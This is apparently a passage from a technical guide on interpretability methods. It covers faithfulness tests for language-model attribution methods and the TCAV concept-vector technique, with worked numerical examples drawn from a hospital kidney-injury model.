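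*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in both tests. A method with higher average scores keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which improves its results whether or not it identified the right words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got better results than integrated gradients, which kept 18.

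Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The tokens' ranking by score stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

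The first two columns below give results for a Llama model on film reviews. The others are averages over five datasets, for Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing blanks out one token's internal vector at a time.

| Method | Words kept | Old sufficiency | New sufficiency, two models | New comprehensiveness, same order |
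|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.487, 0.454 | 0.919, 0.520 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.427, 0.365 | 0.779, 0.499 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.504, 0.458 | 0.864, 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.505, 0.460 | 0.887, 0.517 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.500, 0.467 | 0.878, 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.504, 0.467 | 0.878, 0.493 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.493, 0.461 | 0.768, 0.507 |
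| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.495, 0.463 | 0.766, 0.516 |

Random scores drop from second place to last on sufficiency, as they should. The other seven methods are within 0.02 of each other on each model, so there is little reason in this test to prefer any of them. Grad-ELLM leads on comprehensiveness, but on the model where its lead is larger, that lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, its average on that model would be 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567).

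Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above 50 per cent, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a map to pick out a few decisive words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context to do the task.

### Long documents and reasoning models

Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects AttnLRP, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which had to find facts scattered through a long text. When the model answered directly, the tenth of input tokens with the highest attribution contained 26 per cent of the tokens that mattered. When it reasoned first, that share fell below 10 per cent, because most of the attribution went to the reasoning. The answer does depend most directly on the sentences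 just before it, so the map isn't exactly wrong. But a doctor who wants to know which lab result led to a recommendation needs to trace it back to the patient's record.

Their method, FlashTrace, repeats the attribution. Suppose the first pass gives the prompt 10 per cent of the credit for the answer and the reasoning 90 per cent. A second pass attributes the reasoning itself, giving most weight to its highest-scoring tokens, and assigns 40 per cent of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the same influence through a graph that links each generated piece of text to everything before it, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent.

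Computing time is the other obstacle. Most methods explain one output token at a time, and integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours for an output of 5,000 tokens. FlashTrace adds up the attention from all output tokens to each input token, then computes that input token's contribution once. It took under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method tested. It loses some accuracy, with a deletion score about 10 per cent worse than that of a full token-by-token trace on questions that require several facts.

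*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) takes an approach closer to DeepLIFT. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-text tokens replace the words under study, with the same answer both times. It then divides the change in the answer's log-probability among those words by passing it back through the layers. For a product, it multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs. If an attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and a value from 3 to 4, their product rises by 1.7, from 0.3 to 2.0. The weight gets 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 of that rise, and the value gets 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Negative final scores show which words counted against the answer, and a reader can add up the scores over a sentence.

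DeltaTrace was about as fast as FlashTrace with a single repeat and used less memory (18.8 against 21.5 gigabytes). On Qwen3-8B it had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, but that test replaced words with the end-of-text token that DeltaTrace also uses as its reference. A more independent test measured how well each method found evidence planted in the text. For questions with two facts to find, the top tenth of DeltaTrace's ranking contained 67 per cent of the relevant tokens. For questions with eight, it contained 14 per cent, still the highest share among the seven methods.

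The two studies report very different results for AttnLRP. Both tested the same model on a task where it follows a chain of variable assignments, and both measured the share of relevant tokens that each method ranked in the top tenth. Pan and colleagues report 21 per cent for AttnLRP and 70 per cent for FlashTrace, while Liang and colleagues report 83 per cent for AttnLRP and 72 per cent for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens and ranked only the words in the body of the passage, which may account for the reversal. A team should therefore decide which part of the output to explain and which input words to rank before it runs a planted-signal test on its own documents.

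## Building a concept vector and testing its influence

An analyst can use testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues devised, to measure how the kidney model responds to infection, even though no single cell records it. TCAV leaves the network's weights unchanged.

### From examples to a score

The analyst picks one layer of the network and then follows six steps:

1. Collect a set of stays with an infection and a set of randomly chosen stays.
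2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activation for each stay.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It places a flat boundary between them.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary (its normal), pointing towards the infection side, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
5. For each patient in the class of interest, such as those who developed kidney injury, compute the conceptual sensitivity.
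6. Count the share of these patients whose sensitivity is positive.

The conceptual sensitivity of patient x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activation, h is the rest of the network up to the logit, ∇h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, and v is the CAV. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The TCAV score is

TCAV = (number of patients in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of patients in the class)

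Suppose the layer has just two numbers. The activations average (2, 1) for the infection stays and (0, 0) for the random ones. Subtracting one average from the other is a simple substitute for training a classifier, and it gives (2, 1). The length of this vector is √5, so the CAV is (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45). Four patients developed kidney injury:

| Patient | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
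|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0.45 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 1) | −0.45 | No |
| C | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | Yes |
| D | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.04 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Patient D counts as much as patient C, whose sensitivity is 12 times as large. If patient B's gradient were (−10, 10), the average sensitivity would fall well below zero, but the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could instead use a measure that accounts for size. A sensitivity of zero counts as "not positive", so a score of 0 could mean that the concept lowers every patient's logit or that it has no effect on any of them.

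### Checking that the layer encodes the concept

The classifier's accuracy shows whether the layer separates infection stays from random ones, but only if the analyst measures accuracy on stays not used to train it. With 64 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 60 stays into two groups, even if the analyst assigned the groups by tossing a coin. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set one third the size of the training set. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent.

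The classifier's accuracy also helps a team choose a layer. In the image networks that Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers recognised colours from the activations of every layer, but they recognised objects and people better in later layers. Infection is more abstract than a single high temperature, so a team might expect to find it late in the kidney model.

A CAV can separate the two sets well and still represent something other than its label. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs of CEOs showed people in suits. A hospital team could sort stays with its infection CAV and have a doctor read the top-ranked records. If most of them came from intensive care, whether or not the patient had an infection,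 the CAV would need better examples.

### Testing against fresh random sets

Any two sets of stays produce a CAV, even if both are random, and a meaningless CAV can get a perfect score. If the layers after the chosen one only compute a weighted sum, every patient has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities are equal and the score must be 0 or 1. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that networks approach this condition in the layers nearest the output. A randomly chosen direction in those layers would score close to 1 about half the time.

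Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and a fresh random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect. The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

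An average score can differ significantly from 0.5 even when the difference is small. Suppose the scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 10 runs, t is 1.6, which is not significant. Over 500 runs, t is 11, which is very strong evidence that the average differs from 0.5. But the concept still raises the logit for only 55 per cent of patients in a typical run, and perhaps only slightly for each. A study should report the score, the typical size of the sensitivities and the test result.

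A concept with a high score can also fail the test if the score is inconsistent across runs, as "dotted" did for zebras in one layer of an image network. Passing is weaker evidence than it appears, since Pfau and colleagues found that all of their deliberately irrelevant concepts were significant under the t-test.

### Comparing two related concepts

Infection and the inflammation that follows major surgery both raise temperature, heart rate and white-cell count, so their CAVs are likely to point in similar directions. A high score for infection might only show that the model responds to inflammation of any kind. The analyst can separate the two by training the classifier to distinguish infection stays from surgical stays without an infection, instead of from the random set. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative CAV.

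In the two-number example, suppose the activations of the surgical stays average (2, 0). Their CAV against random stays is (1, 0), which gives sensitivities of 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four patients and a score of 0.75, the same as for infection. The relative CAV points from the surgical average, (2, 0), to the infection average, (2, 1), so it is (0, 1). It gives sensitivities of −1, 1, 0.2 and −0.1 and a score of 0.5. The model therefore responds to what infection and surgery have in common, but not consistently to what distinguishes them.

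With more than two concepts, the analyst can compare each one with all the others together. Kim and colleagues did this for textures, comparing striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones, and many of their published scores come from relative CAVs. Such a score depends on which alternatives the analyst chooses. For example, "striped" could score 0.9 for zebras against dots and mesh but much less against zigzags, which look more like stripes.

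### A classifier or a difference of means

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier for every CAV. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) skips the training. It subtracts the average activation of all the examples, concept and random together, from the average of the concept examples, and scales the result to length 1. This gives the same direction as subtracting the random average from the concept average, whatever the sizes of the two sets. In the example above, with equal numbers of infection and random stays, the overall average is (1, 0.5). Subtracting it from the infection average of (2, 1) leaves (1, 0.5), which points the same way as (2, 1).

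A classifier can find a different direction because its result also depends on how much the activations vary. Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each set. If the two numbers in the example vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1, it divides the difference (2, 1) by these variances to get (0.5, 1). The CAV is then about (0.45, 0.89). Patients A and D now have negative sensitivities and patient B has a positive one, so the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The two methods give the same direction when the activations vary equally in every direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions for this equivalence are strong.

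The comparison used image networks, with 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each CAV. The table gives results for three networks. Repeatability is the average cosine similarity between CAVs from 30 different random sets, where 1 means they all point in the same direction.

| | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-XXL | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per CAV, FastCAV | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per CAV, classifier | 135.4 | 269.6 | 50.5 |
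| Accuracy, FastCAV | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy, classifier | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Repeatability, FastCAV | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Repeatability, classifier | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Similarity between the two methods | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Across all the networks where the two methods could be compared, FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast on average. The layers in these image networks had over 100,000 numbers on average. The speed matters when an analyst needs 500 CAVs for each concept and layer, but the kidney model's layer has only 64 numbers, so either method would take little time.

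The better repeatability is partly due to the design of the test. The test used the same concept images in all 30 repeats, so only the average of the random images could change FastCAV's result. The result might change much more with a different set of 60 pictures of stripes.

With a similarity of about 0.8, the two methods can still give different scores. The two CAVs in the worked example have a similarity of exactly 0.8, yet they gave scores of 0.75 and 0.5. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' TCAV comparisons, however, both methods led to the same conclusions. For example, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged" for ladybirds with both methods.

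Difference of means is a sensible default, partly because a classifier may give weight to activations that only cancel noise, like the suppressor variables described earlier. Recent work often uses it. *ConEx* (2026), which builds saliency maps from concepts, uses it because it is robust to small disturbances. If a classifier gives a very different TCAV score, the team should report both scores.

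### How many random examples

A hospital may have few infection stays, but it has plenty of random ones. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Ten times as many random examples therefore cut the variance to about a tenth. Their experimental results broadly matched this for N from 10 to 300, on image, tabular, text and combined image-text models.

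The proof treats the concept examples as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having few of them. Suppose each number in an activation has a variance of 1 in both sets. With 50 infection stays and N random ones, the variance of each entry in the difference of means is 1/50 + 1/N. Raising N from 50 to 5,000 lowers it only from 0.040 to 0.020. To lower it much further, the team needs more infection stays. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples of each concept, based on classifier accuracy in three image networks.

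More random examples do not always make the TCAV score more stable. Suppose a fifth patient has the gradient (1, −2), which is at right angles to the CAV (2, 1)/√5. The true sensitivity is zero, so small errors in the CAV determine the sign of the measured sensitivity. However large N is, this patient counts as positive in about half of the runs, and the score switches between 0.8 and 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to inputs like this one.

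They recommend difference of means and a large N for a stable CAV. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples across several runs and averaging the scores. A team with 2,000 random stays could do 20 runs with 100 stays each. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is a twentieth of the variance of a single run's score.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues, however, that smaller sets of examples make each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a patient's sensitivity is positive and twice its standard error when the CAV uses all the examples. The estimate then has the right sign 98 per cent of the time. Splitting the examples among four runs doubles the standard error and reduces this to 84 per cent. Averaging the four runs makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the bias towards 0.5.

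They propose computing one CAV from all the examples and replacing each yes-or-no vote with the probability that the sensitivity is positive. The patient just described would count as 0.98, and the one with zero sensitivity would usually get a value between 0 and 1. This vote measures confidence in the sign, not the size of the effect. Patient D's gradient is a tenth of patient A's, but so is its standard error, so both would get the same vote. In tests on bird photographs, the new scores varied less from run to run than ordinary TCAV scores but ranked the concepts in nearly the same order. The choice of method hardly matters for a clear-cut concept, but if the score is close to 0.5, a team should try both before drawing a conclusion.

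### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on image networks for which they could roughly establish the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them. For each network, they replaced the correct captions with random words at a different probability, from 0 to 100 per cent. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly.

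Each class had one CAV made from its pictures and another made from captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different concepts correctly. However, accuracy without captions is only an approximate reference, because a network that can manage without captions may still use them when they are there.

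The team then asked 50 people recruited online to answer the same question using saliency maps. Each participant completed six tasks about one network. In each task, they saw four pictures with maps made by integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. Their ratings correctly identified which was more important only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

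The result is a reason for caution when reading saliency maps by eye, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. Participants in the later study of hidden cues did see TCAV results, but the benefit was limited, as described earlier.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. At grade 4, the concepts doctors use for diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high. This unexpected score was consistent with a known error, since the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. That is more informative than the agreement at grade 4, which mainly shows that the explanation was plausible.

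### What images leave unproved for sequences

Kim and colleagues left sequences to future work. Researchers have since applied the same steps to them. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), for example, uses the steps on recordings of brain activity. The formulas need no changes because they use only activations and gradients. However, the caption experiment doesn't show that the scores will be right for sequences.

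A CAV can depend on when the concept occurs in the examples. Some layers keep separate values for each hour, so the activation is one long list covering all 48 hours. If every infection in the examples began on the first day, the CAV's large entries will mostly belong to first-day hours, and it may miss the model's response to an infection on the second day. Nicolson and colleagues showed a similar problem in images, where a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. The analyst can vary the timing in the examples or restrict the test to a time window.

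Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for a software library of explanation methods, takes the first approach with text. It tests whether a film-review classifier responds to positive adjectives. The adjectives appear at different positions, and every example has seven tokens so that the activations have the same shape.

The tutorial also shows how easily a text concept can pick up something unintended. Its positive examples are mostly words such as "good" and "fantastic" surrounded by full stops, while its neutral examples are fragments of poems. A classifier could separate the two by the full stops alone. The positive concept scored high for positive reviews and lower for negative ones, which suggests that the CAV captures some sentiment. But each group contained three reviews, so the score in any run could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Neutral examples with ordinary adjectives surrounded by the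 same full stops would make a fairer comparison.

Studies of sequence models have so far examined the CAVs more than the correctness of the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments included BERT and a language model with 1.7 billion weights, but they measured how much the results varied, not whether they were right. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) includes a small time-series network and measures how well linear classifiers separate a concept from noise in each layer. This shows where the network encodes the concept, but not whether the network's output depends on it.

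To test that dependence, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, which people can write when the input is text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) pairs short restaurant reviews with versions in which people changed one aspect of the meal, such as the service or the noise. The change in a model's output between the two versions directly measures the concept's effect, and researchers can compare it with what an explanation method reports. Nobody can write the record that a real patient would have produced without the infection, because the infection would have altered dozens of readings over several days. A hospital team could instead run a planted-signal test with simulated infections and check whether the TCAV score rises with the network's actual reliance on infection.

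## When a concept vector or its score misleads

A planted-signal test can show that a TCAV score is wrong, but not why. The classifier may have found the wrong direction, the examples may differ in something besides the concept, or the gradient may not predict the effect of a realistic change. These faults need different tests, and fixing one can make another worse.

### A good classifier can give a bad direction

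Take a layer with two numbers. One contains the concept plus noise, and the other contains only the same noise:

a₁ = concept + noise

a₂ = noise

Here a₂ is a suppressor variable, like the motion sensor described earlier, so a classifier trained to detect the concept subtracts it, which gives the CAV (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the rest of the network uses only a₂, so its gradient is (0, 1). The output doesn't depend on the concept, yet the conceptual sensitivity is −0.71 for every patient, so the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would conclude that the concept consistently lowers the output.

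Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV. Where a classifier finds the weights that best predict the concept from the activation, this vector records how much each number in the activation changes with the concept:

pattern-based CAV = covariance(activation, concept label) / variance(concept label)

For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means. The noise averages out, so the CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0. In practice, small errors in the CAV would make the TCAV score 0 or 1 at random, so its average over many runs would be close to 0.5, as it should be for a concept with no effect.

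The size of the error depends on how much of their noise the two numbers share. If each number also has its own noise, as strong as the shared noise, the best classifier subtracts only half of a₂, so the CAV is about (0.89, −0.45) and the sensitivity is about −0.45.

Differences in scale cause a similar error. Suppose two activations carry the concept equally well, so that the concept's direction and the classifier's are both (1, 1). If the first activation were ten times as large, the concept's direction would be (10, 1). An ordinary logistic regression would compensate by shrinking the first weight to a tenth, making the classifier's direction (0.1, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two directions would fall from 1 to 0.20. Standardising the activations before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

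Measuring the error directly requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, because the difference between their activations is the true direction. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening hand X-rays and changing parts of cartoon birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of one image network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier CAVs, although the classifiers separated the two sets of pictures better.

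In the bird pictures, each of ten species was determined by a single part, such as the beak, so the network had to use that part. For two of three networks, the pattern-based CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. For the third network, every kind of CAV reached the maximum distance. Distance from 0.5 is a flawed measure because a score of 0 would also reach the maximum, even though it would mean that a species' own beak lowers the network's output for that species.

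The advantage of pattern-based CAVs varied between networks when the team used CAVs to reduce reliance on a shortcut, the timestamp. They retrained three networks with a penalty on the gradient along the timestamp's CAV. In one, the timestamp's share of relevance fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with a pattern-based CAV, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with classifier CAVs. In the other two, even the pattern-based CAV lowered it by only 0.02 or 0.03.

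A hospital can't create a matching record without the infection, but it can compute both kinds of CAV and compare their TCAV scores. If the signs differ, shared noise is a likely cause. The classifier may still be the better choice for deciding whether a given patient has an infection, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge.

### High accuracy without the concept

Averaging removes only noise that is unrelated to the concept. Anything that tends to occur with the concept stays in the vector, and you can't detect it from the classifier's accuracy.

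Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built CAVs from pictures that did not contain the concept. For a concept such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless pictures that this classifier had misclassified as horses, and trained a second classifier to tell them from other horseless pictures. Across 148 kinds of object, these false-positive CAVs detected the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary CAVs.

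The average cosine similarity between the two kinds was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". The team concludes that ordinary CAVs owe much of their accuracy to cues such as pasture. However, part of the similarity comes from the design, because the team chose pictures on the horse side of the first classifier's boundary. A classifier trained on those pictures would partly recover the first CAV whatever it represented. The experiment still shows that 74 per cent accuracy doesn't prove that a vector represents its label.

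Stronger evidence comes from pictures in which the team replaced each object's background. The table gives averages over five repeats, with chance at 0.50. Outline-trained CAVs learn from masks that show where the object is. Pooled CAVs are trained on the sum of each feature type over all positions, so they cannot depend on where the object appears. The last column gives the share of the positive evidence for the concept that lies inside the object's outline.

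| CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern-based | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Outline-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Pattern-based, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

Pictures with pasted backgrounds look odd, which may explain some of the drop. But the outline-trained CAVs lost only about 4 percentage points on the same pictures, while the ordinary classifiers lost 28.

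Pattern-based CAVs did worst on new backgrounds, and a small example shows why. A layer has one number for infection and one for intensive care, each 0 or 1. If 90 per cent of the infection stays and 10 per cent of the comparison stays include intensive care, the difference of means is (1, 0.8). After that vector is scaled to unit length, a network whose output depends only on the intensive-care number would have a sensitivity of 0.62 to "infection". A classifier could find the correct direction, (1, 0), because the infection number separates the two sets perfectly. Difference of means therefore cancels noise shared by both sets but picks up whatever accompanies the concept. A classifier can ignore the accompanying cue, but its direction also depends on the noise. More data won't fix the problem, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-based CAVs stopped improving as the number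 of examples grew.

Choosing better-matched examples addresses the cause of the problem. If half of the stays in each set include intensive care, the difference of means is (1, 0). The team can also measure accuracy separately on infections outside intensive care and on intensive-care stays without an infection. But it can match or test only the cues it has thought of.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also test whether a CAV ignores changes that leave the concept alone. For a hospital record, such a change might be moving every reading an hour later. If the change moves the activation by Δz, the score is

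robustness = 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

where v is the CAV and ‖Δz‖ is the length of the move. For a move of (0.3, 0.4) and a CAV of (1, 0), the robustness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. This score is hard to interpret in a large layer. Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so even a meaningless CAV would score close to 1. Every method in the study scored above 0.9.

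### What the concept is compared with

A concept vector computed as a difference of means depends as much on the comparison examples as on the concept examples. *Concept activation vectors* argues that earlier work largely overlooked this dependence, even though the choice of comparison set is rather arbitrary.

The paper's time-series experiment used artificial waves, with "high frequency" as the concept and random noise as the comparison set. The researchers accurately predicted the classifier's error rate in each layer from the averages and spread of the activations, but they did not test what the vector meant. A classifier can separate fast waves from noise by detecting any wave, fast or slow, so slow waves would make a better comparison set for a CAV labelled "high frequency".

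The same researchers also attacked TCAV in an image network. They optimised a vector so that the sensitivities of three classes shifted towards whichever sign they chose. The attack changed the vector directly, so it is a worst case and doesn't show that an ordinary choice of comparison pictures could have the same effect. Brown and Kvinge (2023) had already shown that manipulating the concept examples can make an irrelevant concept look important. An outside auditor should therefore ask for the concept and comparison examples as well as the score.

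A poor comparison set can also produce results that look sensible. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the comparison pictures were random, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when experts had labelled the comparison pictures as lacking the feature. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

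The team then compared the CAVs with each other. In the version with expert-labelled comparison pictures, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, and had zero or negative similarity to all the others. Opposite concepts should not have the most similar CAVs, and this probably happened because both CAVs used the same comparison set. Suppose two unrelated features have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the shared comparison set averages (0, 0, 1). The CAVs then point along (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.5 because both point away from the comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

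### Layers that disagree

An analyst may find that infection raises the predicted risk when tested at one layer and lowers it when tested at the next. In a simple chain of layers, moving along a CAV in the earlier layer produces a movement in the next layer, and the output changes at the same rate for both. So if the two layers' sensitivities differ in more than size, their CAVs must represent different changes.

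CAVs in two different layers usually can't match exactly for every input. Suppose the next layer computes relu(a − 1) and adding the CAV raises a by 0.5. At a = 2, this raises the next layer's value by 0.5, but at a = 0.2 the value stays at zero, so no single CAV in the next layer matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs can match for every input only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a term that repeats every time the CAV is added. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

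To see how often this matters, the team created *Elements*, a dataset of artificial pictures of shapes with controlled colours and textures. Classifiers could identify the shapes from every layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. But for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Choosing the layer with the most accurate classifier would not have prevented this.

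Their consistency score measures how well the layers agree:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random score − 0.5)|

The random score is the average TCAV score of CAVs made from random pictures. If four of five layers score above it, the consistency is 0.6. Consistency averaged 0.84 for *Elements* and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs. Layers disagreed completely in only 5.5 and 2.1 per cent of cases respectively, but consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23 and 14 per cent. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and reporting all the results.

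*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the disagreement between layers. The method compresses each layer's CAV to a common length, trains a network to bring together vectors for the same concept from different layers, and merges them into one global CAV. Decoders then convert the global CAV back into a vector for each layer. The final stage of training directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores. This penalty has three times the weight of a second one, which keeps the vectors close to their earlier versions.

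The repair does make the scores more uniform across layers. For zebras in one image network, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.185 to 0.042 for the "striped" score and from 0.218 to 0.019 for the "dotted" score. But the training directly minimises this variation, so the fall shows that the optimisation worked, not that the scores are correct. The average "dotted" score also fell, from 0.46 to 0.37. An analyst who would have drawn no conclusion from the conflicting layers before the repair would now see seemingly firm evidence that dots count against zebras.

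Forcing the layers to agree can therefore hide a sign that their CAVs mean different things. There is some independent evidence for the global CAVs of He and colleagues. Their heatmaps concentrated more on the relevant texture, and Brown and Kvinge's attack raised the score for "dotted" in the attacked layer from 0.38 to only 0.49, compared with a rise from 0.52 to 0.96 for ordinary TCAV. Neither result shows that the network uses the concept as the score implies. A test on images like those in *Elements*, where researchers control which concepts matter, would be more convincing.

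### Entangled concepts and fixed positions

Two concepts that usually occur together in the training data can have similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of *Elements*. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

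In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class definition. The researchers call the score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using colour. But a network could use redness as a clue and never make a mistake, because anything red in these pictures is a triangle. Testing the network on striped red squares would settle whether it uses colour.

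A table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs is a quick check for entanglement. For the kidney model, a team might expect the CAV for infection to be similar to the one for fever but not the one for old age. If the CAVs for infection and old age are similar, the team can't attribute a high score to infection alone.

Nicolson and colleagues check whether a CAV depends on position by rearranging it to match the layer's layout and computing the length of each position's part. In a layer that keeps two numbers per hour, a CAV with entries (0.6, 0.6) at hour 10 and (0.1, 0) at hour 40 has lengths of 0.85 and 0.10 at those hours, so it mostly represents infection around hour 10. The check only works on a layer with a separate slot for each hour, so it can't be used on a recurrent network's single memory vector.

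For the melanoma network, this check showed that the CAV for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the picture. Retraining it on randomly flipped examples improved its accuracy but evened out the lengths only slightly. Even with flipping, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another, and the two classifiers differed in accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

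### Dividing credit among correlated concepts

A similarity table can reveal that two concepts are entangled, but not which one the network relies on. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examine all the concepts together. For each layer, their method reports how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome, and how much remains unexplained. It works in two steps:

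1. Find the weighted mixture of concepts and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract this pair from the data, find the next, and stop when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent.
2. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight. Give the top concept all the variation it can explain, then give each later concept only what it adds.

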